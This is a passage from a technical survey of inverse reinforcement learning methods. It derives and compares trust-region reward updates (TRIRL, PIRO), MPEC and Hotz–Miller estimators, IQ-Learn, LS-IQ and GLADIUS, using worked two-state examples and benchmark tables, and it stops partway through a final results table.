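The method has a large advantage over GAIL, but its advantage over f-IRL exceeds the spread between seeds only on Ant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping an explicit reward and updating it slowly, which f-IRL also does.

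Zeng and colleagues also took a reward learned on a healthy Ant and used it to train one with two disabled legs. For this test they restricted their reward to depend on the state alone. The new policy scored 188, while policies trained on f-IRL's and AIRL's rewards scored 156 and 130, and one trained on the true reward scored 320.

### Correcting the reward to fit the policy

If the policy lags behind the reward, a program can also move the reward back to one for which the policy is soft-optimal. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) show in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this correction takes a single division.

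#### The reward update

They maximise causal entropy minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the learner's visits to the expert's. A large $\beta$ makes the match nearly exact. Their update, which comes from earlier work by Arenz and colleagues, moves the whole reward function a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way towards a target:

$$\tilde r=(1-\epsilon)\,r+\epsilon\,\beta\log\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}}{\rho_\pi}.$$

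Here $\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy for $r$. The target is high for pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner does. At the optimum, the reward equals its target.

The classical loop would now find the soft-optimal policy for $\tilde r$. Diwan and colleagues instead search only within a trust region, a set of policies whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy stays below a limit. The limit's Lagrange multiplier $\eta\ge0$ is large when the limit strongly constrains the policy and zero when it has no effect.

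#### The derivation

With its multiplier, the restricted problem is to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{\pi'}\big[\tilde r-\log\pi'\big]-\eta\,\mathbb E_{\pi'}\big[\log\pi'-\log\pi\big]$$

over the new policy $\pi'$. Collecting the $\log\pi'$ terms and dividing by $1+\eta$ turns this into

$$\mathbb E_{\pi'}\Big[\frac{\tilde r+\eta\log\pi}{1+\eta}-\log\pi'\Big],$$

which is return plus entropy for a different reward, with no limit on the policy. The new policy is therefore globally soft-optimal for the reward $(\tilde r+\eta\log\pi)/(1+\eta)$.

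This reward contains the old policy, which is inconvenient. But the old policy was soft-optimal for $r$, so

$$\log\pi(a|s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]-V(s).$$

The last two terms are potential shaping, with the soft value $V$ as the potential. They do not affect the soft-optimal policy, so we can replace $\log\pi$ with $r$. Substituting the formula for $\tilde r$ then gives

$$\frac{\tilde r+\eta\, r}{1+\eta}=r+\frac{\epsilon}{1+\eta}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}}{\rho_\pi}-r\Big).$$

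This is the same update with a smaller step, $\epsilon/(1+\eta)$. If $\eta=4$, a policy that is optimal within the trust region for a step of 0.5 is globally soft-optimal for a step of 0.1. The program keeps the policy and shortens the reward step to match, so the next round starts with a policy that is globally soft-optimal for the new reward. The argument doesn't depend on the target, so the same correction would work for an ordinary gradient step.

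The result holds in the two-state process. We take $\beta=1$ and start from a reward of zero, whose soft-optimal policy goes with probability 0.165. A step of 0.5 gives a reward of $-0.654$ for staying and 0.157 for going and for each step in B. The soft-optimal policy for this reward goes with probability 0.579. With $\eta=4$, the best restricted policy goes with probability 0.258, and it is also the soft-optimal policy for the reward that a step of 0.1 gives.

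#### What the shorter step does for the dual

In the example, the dual function for this objective is

$$V(A)+10\,\beta\log\Big(\tfrac1{10}\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\,e^{-r(s,a)/\beta}\Big).$$

The table shows its value after a first step of different lengths.

| Reward step | Chance of "go" | Dual value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.165 | 1.802 |
| 0.1 | 0.258 | 1.515 |
| 0.2 | 0.349 | 1.394 |
| 0.5 | 0.579 | 1.623 |
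| 1 | 0.807 | 3.359 |
| (Minimum) | 0.398 | 1.379 |

A full step overshoots so far that the dual value nearly doubles. With $\eta=4$, the full step shrinks to 0.2 and nearly reaches the minimum.

Diwan and colleagues describe the improvement in the dual as monotonic, but their proof shows only that the update points in an improving direction, because its inner product with the gradient is a sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences and so can't be negative. A good direction guarantees improvement only if the step is short enough, as the last row before the minimum shows. The trust region helps keep the step short, but the theorem gives no limit on its length that would guarantee improvement.

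#### The algorithm

Each round of Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning (TRIRL) goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and train a classifier to tell the expert's pairs from the learner's. Its log-odds estimate $\log(\rho_{\pi_E}/\rho_\pi)$.
2. Form the provisional reward $\tilde r$ with a step of $\epsilon$.
3. Improve the policy on $\tilde r$ within the trust region, and record the multiplier $\eta$.
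4. Go back to the old reward and update it with a step of $\epsilon/(1+\eta)$.

The first step of TRIRL resembles GAIL. However, GAIL uses the classifier's latest output as the reward, whereas TRIRL blends it into a running average of all the earlier outputs. This average is the multiplier from the dual problem, and it does not become constant when the learner matches the expert.

The method starts from a zero reward and a uniformly random policy. The theorem requires this policy to be soft-optimal for the zero reward, which it is when every state offers the same choice of actions and the process never ends. In the two-state process, B has only one action, so a run there should start at a probability of 0.165 instead of 0.5.

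On a small grid world, where Diwan and colleagues could calculate all the visits exactly, the method recovered the expert's policy and the dual improved in every round.

#### Where the practical version departs from the theorem

With continuous states and actions, a neural network trained on limited data estimates the visit ratio, so the target contains errors. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO, updates the policy a number of times but leaves it only roughly optimal within the trust region.

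The running average would also require storing every classifier trained so far. TRIRL keeps only the most recent ones, usually 80 to 120, and fits one network to the older part of the reward. Errors in this fit matter less with each round, because the weight on old rewards shrinks.

TRIRL departs most from the theorem in its treatment of $\eta$. The theorem limits the average divergence over states and has a single multiplier. The main version of TRIRL uses a projection layer in the policy network to enforce a limit in every state separately, which produces a different multiplier for each state. It then uses the largest multiplier for the whole reward. This makes the reward step shorter than most states need, but the new policy is no longer exactly soft-optimal for the corrected reward.

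A second version stays closer to the theorem. It fixes $\eta$ in advance and penalises the policy's objective by $\eta$ times the average divergence. Choosing $\eta$ is hard because the right value depends on the scale of the reward.

#### Imitation results

The tests covered eight simulated tasks. Five were standard walking and running tasks, one used a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, and two used a Unitree G1 humanoid, one for walking and one for running. Each method ran with 20 random seeds. The first six tasks had 30 demonstrations from a trained expert. The humanoid tasks used motion-capture recordings, about 35 for walking and 9 for running, which contain states but no actions.

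The main measure is the interquartile mean, the average over the middle half of the runs, on a scale where the expert scores 1.

| Method | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|
| TRIRL, limit in every state | 0.788 |
| TRIRL, fixed $\eta$ | 0.629 |
| GAIL | 0.330 |
| LS-IQ | 0.180 |
| AIRL | 0.169 |

The main version of TRIRL scored 2.4 times as high as GAIL, the best of the older methods in this comparison. The fixed-$\eta$ version did well on the standard tasks but poorly on the humanoid robot, where its limit on the policy was too weak.

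GAIL's score is low compared with its original results. One likely reason is that Diwan and colleagues also learned a reward for the state that follows a fall. Without this, a learner whose adversarial reward is always positive learns to stay upright to collect more of it, which helps on walking tasks whatever the demonstrations contain. They also implemented and tuned all the methods in this table themselves.

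In a separate comparison, the newer method Successor Feature Matching scored slightly higher than TRIRL on Half-Cheetah (1.07 against 1.05) but far lower on Ant (0.36 against 1.00).

TRIRL takes more computation per step than GAIL. On Ant, a million environment steps took about 82 seconds with a buffer of 100 classifiers, versus 51 seconds for GAIL. However, TRIRL was less sensitive to how much the classifier was trained. Diwan and colleagues varied the number of classifier gradient steps from a tenth of the number of policy steps to twenty times that number. TRIRL's score on Ant stayed high throughout this range, while GAIL's performance changed greatly.

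#### Which parts matter

The reward correction is necessary for the gain. Diwan and colleagues tested whether the projection layer, which is a strong policy optimiser, or the averaging of many classifiers could explain the gain without it. GAIL with the projection layer performed poorly, and so did a version that averaged the buffer of classifiers but left out the correction, as if $\eta$ were zero.

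Other choices made less difference. Calculating a separate step size for each state did not consistently improve on using the largest multiplier. A buffer with a single classifier still outperformed GAIL, though larger buffers made training steadier. On three tasks the final score barely changed as $\epsilon$ varied from 0.01 to 0.8, perhaps because a larger $\epsilon$ also produces a larger $\eta$.

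#### Retraining and transfer

Each corrected reward has a globally soft-optimal policy close to the expert's, so a new learner trained from scratch on the final reward should reach the same behaviour. To test this, Diwan and colleagues froze the rewards and trained new policies on them, with new seeds, in the original environment and in changed ones. The changed environments were a flipped maze, an Ant with shortened and disabled front legs, and a Half-Cheetah running against the wind or under Martian gravity. For these tests, TRIRL used a reward linear in learned features.

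| Task | Training: TRIRL | Training: AIRL | Retraining: TRIRL | Retraining: AIRL | Transfer: TRIRL | Transfer: AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 1.03 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.63 (wind), 0.30 (gravity) | 0.16 (wind), −0.10 (gravity) |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.12 | Not tested | Not tested |

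On Hopper, TRIRL performed worse than AIRL in training, but retraining on TRIRL's reward gave better results. AIRL's score fell from 0.68 to 0.12 on retraining, as one would expect if its reward works only near the policy it was trained with. TRIRL itself scored 0.49, compared with 0.81 on the same task in the main experiments, so the restriction to linear features may have lowered its performance.

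TRIRL's rewards do not fully match the theory either. If they were exact, retraining would reproduce the original score, but Ant's score drops from 0.91 to 0.63. Ant then scores higher with disabled legs than with healthy ones, which suggests that the scores also depend on how well PPO optimises a given reward.

Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail to converge if the trust region is too wide and becomes very slow if the region is too narrow.

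### A trust region for the reward

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, put the limit on the reward instead of the policy. They want every reward update to raise the likelihood of the expert's behaviour, or at least not lower it.

Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the expected log-likelihood, which with unlimited data is the negative of the min-max loss. Suppose the program has the exact soft-optimal policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the current weights. Keeping this policy fixed while the reward changes gives an approximation that is easy to compute,

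$$\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[r_\theta]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[r_\theta]-H(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

It has the same value and slope as $\ell$ at the current weights. Elsewhere it is too optimistic, because it ignores the policy's response to the new reward. Chen and colleagues bound the error:

$$\ell(\theta)\;\ge\;\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)-C\max_{s,a}\big|r_\theta(s,a)-r_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big|.$$

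The Trust Region Reward Optimization framework maximises the right-hand side in each round. The two sides are equal at the old weights, so the maximum can't be lower than the old likelihood, and the likelihood never falls.

#### How much the guarantee is worth

The guarantee assumes that the program solves every inner problem exactly, so in theory it does not save any policy computation.

The constant $C$ is also so large that the best choice under the bound is to leave the reward unchanged. It is at least $2|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$, and for two actions, rewards between $-1$ and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the full formula gives about 111,000. The expert and the learner each make $1/(1-\gamma)$ visits in total. If the largest change to any entry of the reward is $\varepsilon$, $\ell_{\text{old}}$ can therefore rise by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20\,\varepsilon$ in this case, while the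 penalty is $111{,}000\,\varepsilon$. Since $C$ always exceeds $2/(1-\gamma)$, the penalty for any change is larger than the possible gain, and the likelihood avoids falling only because the reward stays the same.

Chen and colleagues note that the theoretical constant leads to very small updates, and that the search has to widen if the bound is highest at the old reward. The calculation shows that the bound is highest there in every round. Penalising the squared change would avoid this, because for small changes the square shrinks faster than the gain.

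Zeng and colleagues prove that the gradient of the likelihood changes at a limited rate, which already implies a bound of this kind. When the inner problem is solved exactly, every plain gradient step that is short enough also improves the likelihood. In the two-state process, the curvature never exceeds 7.28 for non-negative $\theta$, so any step size up to $1/7.28=0.137$ is short enough.

#### The practical method

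Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO) replaces $C$ with an adjustable coefficient $\mu$, and the largest change in the reward with the square root of the summed squared changes over sampled pairs. After each round, it compares the change in the reward with a target, raising $\mu$ if the change was too large and lowering it if the change was too small. It obtains the policy from a few rounds of soft actor-critic. This procedure has no monotonic guarantee, but limiting the change in the reward is sensible because, as in the two-time-scale analysis, the policy can follow a slower reward more easily.

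With one expert trajectory per task and five runs, PIRO had the highest average return on four of five standard walking and running tasks. On Ant it reached 5,967, compared with 5,383 for single-loop likelihood and 5,926 for the expert. On the fifth, Hopper, it reached 3,362, compared with 3,536 for GAIL.

PIRO also outperformed the alternatives in three mazes for a four-legged robot. In the largest, it scored 8.8, while the expert scored 11.5 and the best alternative 3.4. In the medium maze, it scored only 9.4, compared with the expert's 26.9. Each iteration took 96 to 178 seconds, about the same as single-loop likelihood but far longer than GAIL's 3 to 14 seconds. Chen and colleagues argue that PIRO makes up for this because its steadier training needs fewer iterations.

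### Choosing a method

| Method | Result of a run | Guarantee in theory | What the practical version gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | A policy | A small step reduces the mismatch if the classifier is fully fitted | The full fit |
| Single-loop likelihood | A reward and a policy | Approximate stationary point after about $\epsilon^{-2}$ rounds; global optimum for linear rewards | Exact evaluation of each policy |
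| TRIRL | A reward and a policy | Each policy is soft-optimal for the corrected reward | Exact visit ratios, an exact policy step and a single multiplier |
| PIRO | A reward and a policy | The likelihood never falls if every inner problem is solved exactly | Exact inner solutions and the theoretical penalty |

If the state table is small, the exact loop runs in seconds and its errors are easier to find, so none of these methods is worth using. GAIL is reasonable when the goal is a policy for one environment and nobody needs the reward afterwards. The penalty from Luo and colleagues takes one extra line of code and is worth trying first if training oscillates.

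TRIRL has the best evidence of the four methods for cases when the reward itself matters and a fast parallel simulator is available. Its policy step uses only fresh data, so it needs many interactions with the simulator. Single-loop likelihood and PIRO suit slower simulators better because they build on soft actor-critic, which reuses old data. They are also simpler to add to an existing program. The published results do not show whether TRIRL or PIRO is better, because neither paper tests the other's method and the two use different numbers of demonstrations.

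### Signs that the policy is lagging

When the policy lags behind the reward, a reward update can go in the wrong direction. This happens in the two-state process if the single-loop run uses a step size of 1 instead of 0.1. After two reward steps, $\theta$ is 0.602 and should rise towards the correct value of 0.693. But the policy still reflects the larger reward from the previous round, so it goes with probability 0.566 instead of the soft-optimal 0.462. As a result, the learner makes 0.177 more visits to B than the expert, whereas the soft-optimal policy would have made 0.122 fewer. The update therefore lowers $\theta$ to 0.425, further from the correct value. This run recovers within a few rounds, but a run on a larger problem may not.

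The most direct test of whether the inner loop has converged is to freeze the reward and continue training the policy. If the policy's return plus entropy keeps rising, or its visits keep shifting, the inner loop had not converged. In the example, with further training, the probability of going would fall from 0.566 to 0.462, and the gap in visits would change sign.

One can also check the policy without more training by comparing $Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)$ across the actions in a state. The values should all be equal. In the example they are 5.99 for going and 6.37 for staying, so the policy should stay more often. With neural networks, $Q$ is only an estimate, so small differences mean little.

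Another test is to repeat the run with half the reward step size, or twice as many policy updates per round. If the final reward changes noticeably, the original run updated the reward too fast.

Each method also has its own warning signs. In GAIL, a classifier that separates the two data sets almost perfectly for many rounds means the policy is learning too slowly relative to the classifier. In TRIRL, the multiplier $\eta$ shows how strongly the trust region constrains the policy. A persistently large $\eta$ makes the reward steps very short, so the run is slow but not necessarily wrong. In PIRO, a coefficient $\mu$ that keeps growing means the reward keeps changing by more than the target amount.

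## Removing the loop: joint programs, choice probabilities and Q-functions

A program that starts from a reward has to compute the values that go with it, and in that direction the soft Bellman equation is a fixed-point problem. In the opposite direction it is only a subtraction. Any table of action values $Q$ is correct for exactly one reward,

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V_Q(s'),\qquad V_Q(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

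In the two-state process, suppose both actions in A have a Q-value of 6.238 and the single action in B has a Q-value of 6.931. Then $V(A)=6.238+\log 2=6.931$. The reward for staying is $6.238-0.9\times6.931=0$, the reward for going is also 0, and the reward in B is $0.1\times6.931=0.693$ per step.

A method can therefore avoid the inner loop by treating the values as unknowns, or by estimating them from the expert's choices and subtracting afterwards. But it may then need a transition model, extra assumptions about the reward, or a way to avoid a bias caused by random transitions.

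### Private shocks and entropy lead to the same equations

Economists developed the earliest of these methods for dynamic discrete choice models, where a person picks the action that maximises $Q(s,a)$ plus a private shock. The methods also apply to the entropy-regularised model because the two models match when the shocks are independent Gumbel variables with unit scale and mean zero.

Kang's proof begins with the best available option. A Gumbel variable with location $\nu$ falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-(x-\nu)})$. The probability that several independent ones all fall below $x$ is the product,

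$$\exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_a e^{\nu_a}\Big),$$

which is the formula for another Gumbel variable, with location $\log\sum_a e^{\nu_a}$. The best option is therefore worth $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ on average, which is the soft value. A similar integral gives each action's chance of being the best, and the result is the softmax.

The entropy bonus also has a counterpart, which is the average shock to the chosen action. When the agent chooses action $a$, the shock to that action averages $-\log\pi(a|s)$, and averaging this over the agent's choices gives the entropy. If an agent goes half the time and stays otherwise, the shock to its chosen action averages $\log2=0.693$. Every shock averages zero before the choice, but the agent goes when the shocks favour going and stays when they favour staying. When the agent chooses an action that it takes only 1% of the time, the shock to that action averages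 4.6.

The two models therefore give the same values as well as the same behaviour. Shocks with a different mean would add a constant to every value without changing the choices.

### Solving for rewards and values together

The nested estimator computes exact values for every candidate reward, including the many it will discard. Su and Judd (2012) avoided this by making the values unknowns alongside the reward parameters. As Kang describes it, their estimator maximises the likelihood of the observed choices subject to the Bellman equation:

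$$\max_{\theta,\,V}\;\sum_i\log\pi_{\theta,V}(a_i|s_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp\Big(r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big)\;\text{ for every } s.$$

Economists call this approach mathematical programming with equilibrium constraints (MPEC). The constraints have to hold only when the solver finishes, so the values can be wrong for the current reward until then. The solver adjusts the values and the reward together.

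The min-max problem can take the same form. With a linear reward, it becomes

$$\min_{\theta,\,V}\;\sum_s p_0(s)V(s)-\theta\cdot\mu_E\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s)\ge\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big).$$

Replacing the equation with an inequality is harmless. Any $V$ that satisfies the inequalities is at least as large as the true soft value in every state, because applying the Bellman update to it repeatedly can only lower it. Minimising then pushes the values down to the true ones wherever they affect the objective. The gain is convexity, since a log-sum-exp of linear functions is convex. (With a plain maximum in place of the log-sum-exp, the constraints are the linear inequalities of the value certificate described earlier.)

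The multipliers in this program are the learner's visits to each state, since setting the derivative with respect to $V$ to zero gives the Bellman flow constraints. This reverses the original matching problem, where visits were the variables and rewards were the multipliers.

In the two-state process, substituting $V(B)=10\theta$ leaves two unknowns, $\theta$ and $V(A)$. At $\theta=0$ and $V(A)=0$, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is $\log2$, so this starting guess violates the constraint by 0.693. If the multiplier starts at the expert's 1.818 visits to A, one Newton step on the optimality conditions reaches $\theta=0.693$ and $V(A)=6.931$ exactly, without the solver ever computing the soft values for $\theta=0$. This case is unusually easy because the starting guess already gives both actions probability 0.5.

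The program still needs the transition probabilities and a value for every state. With a million states, it has over a million unknowns and a million nonlinear constraints. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, credit Su and Judd's formulation with a large gain in speed but note that it does not scale with the number of state variables. They call it a linear program, but the log-sum-exp in the soft Bellman equation makes the constraints nonlinear.

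### Reading values off the expert's choices

Hotz and Miller (1993) took a different route, starting from the observation that the expert's choice probabilities already contain information about values. Taking logarithms of the softmax for two actions in the same state gives

$$\log\pi_E(a|s)-\log\pi_E(b|s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

An analyst who has estimated the expert's policy therefore knows how much better one action is than another in each state, without knowing the reward. Only the level of the values in each state is still unknown.

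To find the level, the analyst fixes the reward of one action in each state, known as the anchor action and written $a_s$. The softmax gives $Q(s,a_s)=V(s)+\log\pi_E(a_s|s)$, and the Bellman equation gives a second expression for the same quantity. Setting them equal yields

$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\log\pi_E(a_s|s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

This equation is linear in $V$ and contains no unknown reward, so the analyst solves it only once. The differences then give the other action values, and a subtraction gives the rewards.

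Let staying be the anchor action in A, with a reward of zero. The equation becomes $V(A)=\log2+0.9\,V(A)$, so $V(A)=6.931$ and both actions in A are worth 6.238. In the model, going earns nothing in itself, so B must be worth $6.238/0.9=6.931$, and the reward per step in B is 0.693. If B's only action were instead used as an anchor with a reward of zero, the analyst would find a one-off reward of 6.238 for going, which produces the same behaviour.

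The linear equation can also be solved by simulating an agent that starts in $s$ and takes the anchor action at every step, then adding up the discounted values of $r(s,a_s)-\log\pi_E(a_s|s)$. In the example, the agent stays in A for ever and collects 0.693 per step, for a discounted total of 6.931. Kang points out that the agent must follow the anchor action because drawing actions from the expert's policy would solve a different equation.

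#### Errors in the probabilities and the transitions

Small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can produce larger errors in the quantities computed from them. A hundred recordings of the two-state expert contain about 200 choices in A, so the estimated probability of staying has a standard error of about 0.035. The resulting standard errors are 0.71 for $V(A)$ and 0.086 for $\theta$. The problem is worse for actions the expert seldom takes, because the logarithm of a probability near zero is very sensitive to errors.

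The transition probabilities are a larger difficulty. The simulation uses them at every step, so errors in them accumulate over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. If the analyst has to estimate them without assuming a particular form, the error shrinks more slowly as data are added when there are more state variables. Kang concludes that the method replaces the nested estimator's exponential computation with an exponential need for data.

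Some problems have a structure that avoids most of this. Replacing a bus engine resets the mileage to 1, whatever it was before. With replacement as the anchor action, at the same cost for every mileage $x$, the linear equation gives

$$V(x)-V(1)=\log\pi_E(\text{replace}|1)-\log\pi_E(\text{replace}|x).$$

The replacement probabilities alone determine the relative value of every mileage, so computing it requires no simulation. Economists call this property finite dependence. The reward for keeping an old engine still depends on how quickly the mileage rises.

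Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019) tried to avoid the need for a transition model by using recorded transitions directly. One of their methods, temporal-difference learning, repeatedly moves the estimated value of a state towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next recorded state. Kang gives an example in which this kind of update diverges. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, every reward is zero and $\gamma=0.99$. The estimates are $\theta$ for state 1 and $2\theta$ for state 2, so $\theta=0$ is correct. But if 99% of the data come from state 1, the average update adds about $0.97\,\alpha\,\theta$ to $\theta$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Any nonzero starting value therefore grows without limit.

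Such an imbalance can arise here because the log contains the states the expert visited while using all its actions, whereas the equation describes an agent that takes only anchor actions. Adusumilli and Eckardt's other method holds the old estimates fixed while fitting new ones. This makes each fit an ordinary regression, but the sequence of fits can still fail to converge.

### Making the action values the unknown

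*Inverse soft Q-learning* puts the subtraction into the min-max objective. Garg and colleagues' *IQ-Learn* (2021) uses the fact that the soft-optimal policy depends only on the action values. It proves that, for any fixed policy, rewards and action values correspond one to one, so a program can search over $Q$ instead of rewards.

For the reward $r_Q$, the table $Q$ satisfies the soft Bellman equation by construction. The best policy is then the softmax of $Q$, and its return plus entropy is $\sum_s p_0(s)V_Q(s)$. The inner maximisation has a closed-form answer, and the policy player disappears. With a penalty of strength $k$ on squared rewards, the problem becomes

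$$\min_Q\;\sum_s p_0(s)V_Q(s)-\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\,r_Q(s,a)+k\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\,r_Q(s,a)^2.$$

Every term in this loss is an average over the expert's data or the starting states. If the number of actions is modest, gradient descent on a single network can minimise the loss without interacting with the environment.

#### Without the penalty, the method is cloning

The first two terms are the min-max loss in terms of $Q$. With the expert's true visits, the return decomposition reduces them to

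$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big(V_Q(s)-Q(s,a)\big),$$

which is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions. Without a penalty, the method is therefore behavioural cloning with a network whose outputs happen to be called action values.

Kang notes that adding the same number to all the action values in a state leaves the first two terms unchanged and alters the reward only by potential shaping. Only the penalty distinguishes between these rewards, and it favours small ones whether or not they are true.

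In the two-state process, as $k$ shrinks towards zero, the chosen reward approaches $-0.567$ for staying, 0.057 for going and 0.057 for each step in B. The soft-optimal agent goes half the time under this reward, as it does with 0.693 per step in B.

#### The reward depends on the old dynamics

The formula for $r_Q$ contains the transition probabilities, so an arbitrary shift in the values adds terms to the reward that cancel only under those probabilities. The two rewards in the example are therefore equivalent only under the original dynamics. If B's single action instead leads back to A, the soft-optimal agent still goes from A with probability 0.5 under the reward of 0.693 per step in B, but with probability 0.593 under the reward obtained with the penalty.

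Random transitions also make training harder, because computing $r_Q$ requires the average of $V_Q$ over all possible next states, but a log contains only one next state for each recorded action. Using that state in place of the average biases the squared penalty but not the first two terms of the loss.

Kostrikov and colleagues had already used the substitution in ValueDICE (2020), which minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's visits and the expert's. Kang cites Li and colleagues (2022), who later found that ValueDICE's advantage over a strong cloning baseline came entirely from differences in architecture and regularisation.

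#### Fixed rewards for the expert and the learner

With continuous actions, the log-sum-exp becomes an integral that a program usually can't evaluate, so it has to train a policy network to approximate the softmax. This brings back part of the inner loop. Al-Hafez and colleagues add that penalising rewards only on the expert's data is unstable in this setting. In practice, IQ-Learn also penalises rewards on the learner's data, which requires interaction with the environment.

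They show that this version is ordinary reinforcement learning in disguise. Let the penalty be $k$ times the squared reward, averaged equally over the expert's and the learner's visits. The terms for the expert's visits are then $r-\tfrac k2r^2$, and completing the square gives

$$r-\tfrac k2r^2=-\tfrac k2\Big(r-\tfrac1k\Big)^2+\tfrac1{2k}.$$

The corresponding terms for the learner's visits contain $(r+\tfrac1k)^2$. The program therefore fits action values as though every expert transition had reward $1/k$ and every learner transition had reward $-1/k$.

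This view reveals a mistake in IQ-Learn, which assigns a value of zero to the end of an episode. With $k=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that receives $-1$ on every step has a value of $-100$, so ending the episode early looks like a large improvement. LS-IQ instead assigns the final state a value of 100 in the expert's data and $-100$ in the learner's. In a small navigation task where one region ends the episode, the agent did not reach the goal consistently with IQ-Learn's rule but solved the task with LS-IQ's.

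LS-IQ also replaces the changing targets for the expert's action values with the constant $1/(k(1-\gamma))$. Al-Hafez and colleagues give only an intuitive justification for this and acknowledge that it biases the method towards expert data, but it improved performance considerably. The correction for the policy's effect on the penalty has a stronger theoretical basis but made little difference to performance.

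LS-IQ matched or outperformed GAIL, IQ-Learn and two other methods across six simulated walking and running tasks. It did worse than GAIL in a later comparison by Diwan and colleagues, so its advantage seems to depend on the tasks and the tuning.

#### Text generation

Transitions are deterministic when a language model writes text. The state is the text so far, and an action appends a token (a word or part of one) to form the next state. Because each action leads to only one next state, the average over next states has a single term and the sampling bias vanishes. Kang and colleagues cite Rafailov and colleagues (2024), among others, for such settings.

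The return decomposition also has no luck term here, so if rewards are undiscounted, the log-probability of a response is its total reward minus the value of the prompt. If a soft-optimal policy assigns log-probabilities of $-20$ and $-23$ to two responses to the same prompt, the first has 3 more units of total reward. This does not determine how the reward is divided among the tokens.

### A likelihood with a Bellman penalty

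Kang and colleagues combine the choice-probability argument with a single network for $Q$. The likelihood determines the differences between actions in a state, and the Bellman equation for the anchor action determines the level. Their objective, which they call an empirical risk, adds the two errors and averages them over the log:

$$-\log\pi_Q(a|s)\;+\;\mathbf 1\{a=a_s\}\Big(r(s,a_s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_Q(s')\mid s,a_s]-Q(s,a_s)\Big)^2.$$

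The second term applies only where the expert took the anchor action, because the reward is known there. With unlimited data, the minimiser is the true $Q$ on every state the expert reaches.

#### The double-sampling problem

The expectation inside the square is the hard part. Replacing it with the value of the recorded next state adds a variance term, so the average squared error becomes

$$\text{(Bellman error)}^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V_Q(s')\mid s,a\big).$$

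Suppose an action with a reward of zero leads to states worth 0 and 10 with equal probability, and $\gamma=0.9$. The correct action value is 4.5. The sampled targets are 0 and 9, so the average squared error is 20.25 even though the Bellman error is zero. A program can lower this average by moving the values of the two next states closer together, which makes them wrong. More data does not help, because the variance comes from the environment.

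Two independent next states for the same state and action would solve this "double sampling" problem, because the product of their errors has the right average. However, a log almost never contains such pairs.

Kang and colleagues instead train a second function $\zeta(s,a)$ to predict $V_Q(s')$, and subtract $\gamma^2(V_Q(s')-\zeta(s,a))^2$ from the squared error. In the example, the best prediction is 5, which removes exactly 20.25. A prediction of 4 removes 21.06 and leaves a corrected error of $-0.81$, so a poor prediction makes the Bellman error look too small.

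The GLADIUS algorithm alternates between one gradient step on $\zeta$ and one on $Q$. It then recovers the reward as $Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\zeta(s,a)$, which needs no transition model. If transitions are deterministic, $\zeta$ is unnecessary.

#### What the convergence theorem covers

The objective is not convex in the network's parameters. The proof relies on a weaker property, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

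$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\;\ge\;c\,\big(f(x)-f^*\big)\quad\text{for some } c>0,$$

where $f^*$ is the minimum. A function such as $x^2+3\sin^2x$ has this property without being convex. Wherever the gradient is zero, $f$ must equal $f^*$, so gradient descent cannot stop at a merely local minimum.

The sum of the two functions also has this property, because the likelihood controls the differences between actions and the anchor term controls the levels. This is not true of every sum of two functions with the property. In the most favourable case, the error in $Q$ shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$ with the number of recorded transitions and as $T^{-1/4}$ with the number of gradient steps. Halving both parts of the error therefore takes four times as many transitions and sixteen times as many steps.

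The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true $Q$. It also assumes that small changes to the parameters can move the network's outputs at all the recorded states and actions independently, which requires at least as many parameters as outputs. Kang and colleagues verify this for linear models with suitable features and for extremely wide networks whose parameters stay close to their initial values.

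Their largest experiment does not satisfy that assumption. Its 800 training trajectories of 100 steps contain practically no repeated states, which gives about 160,000 outputs for two actions. But a network with one input for each of 101 variables and two hidden layers of ten units has only 1,152 parameters. The good results there are therefore evidence of how the method performs in practice, not an illustration of the theorem.

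#### Results on the bus-engine problem

The experiments simulate Rust's problem with known answers. Maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage, replacement costs 5, and the discount factor is 0.95. The table gives the average percentage error in the recovered reward.

| Method | Known in advance | 50 trajectories | 1,000 trajectories | 5,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
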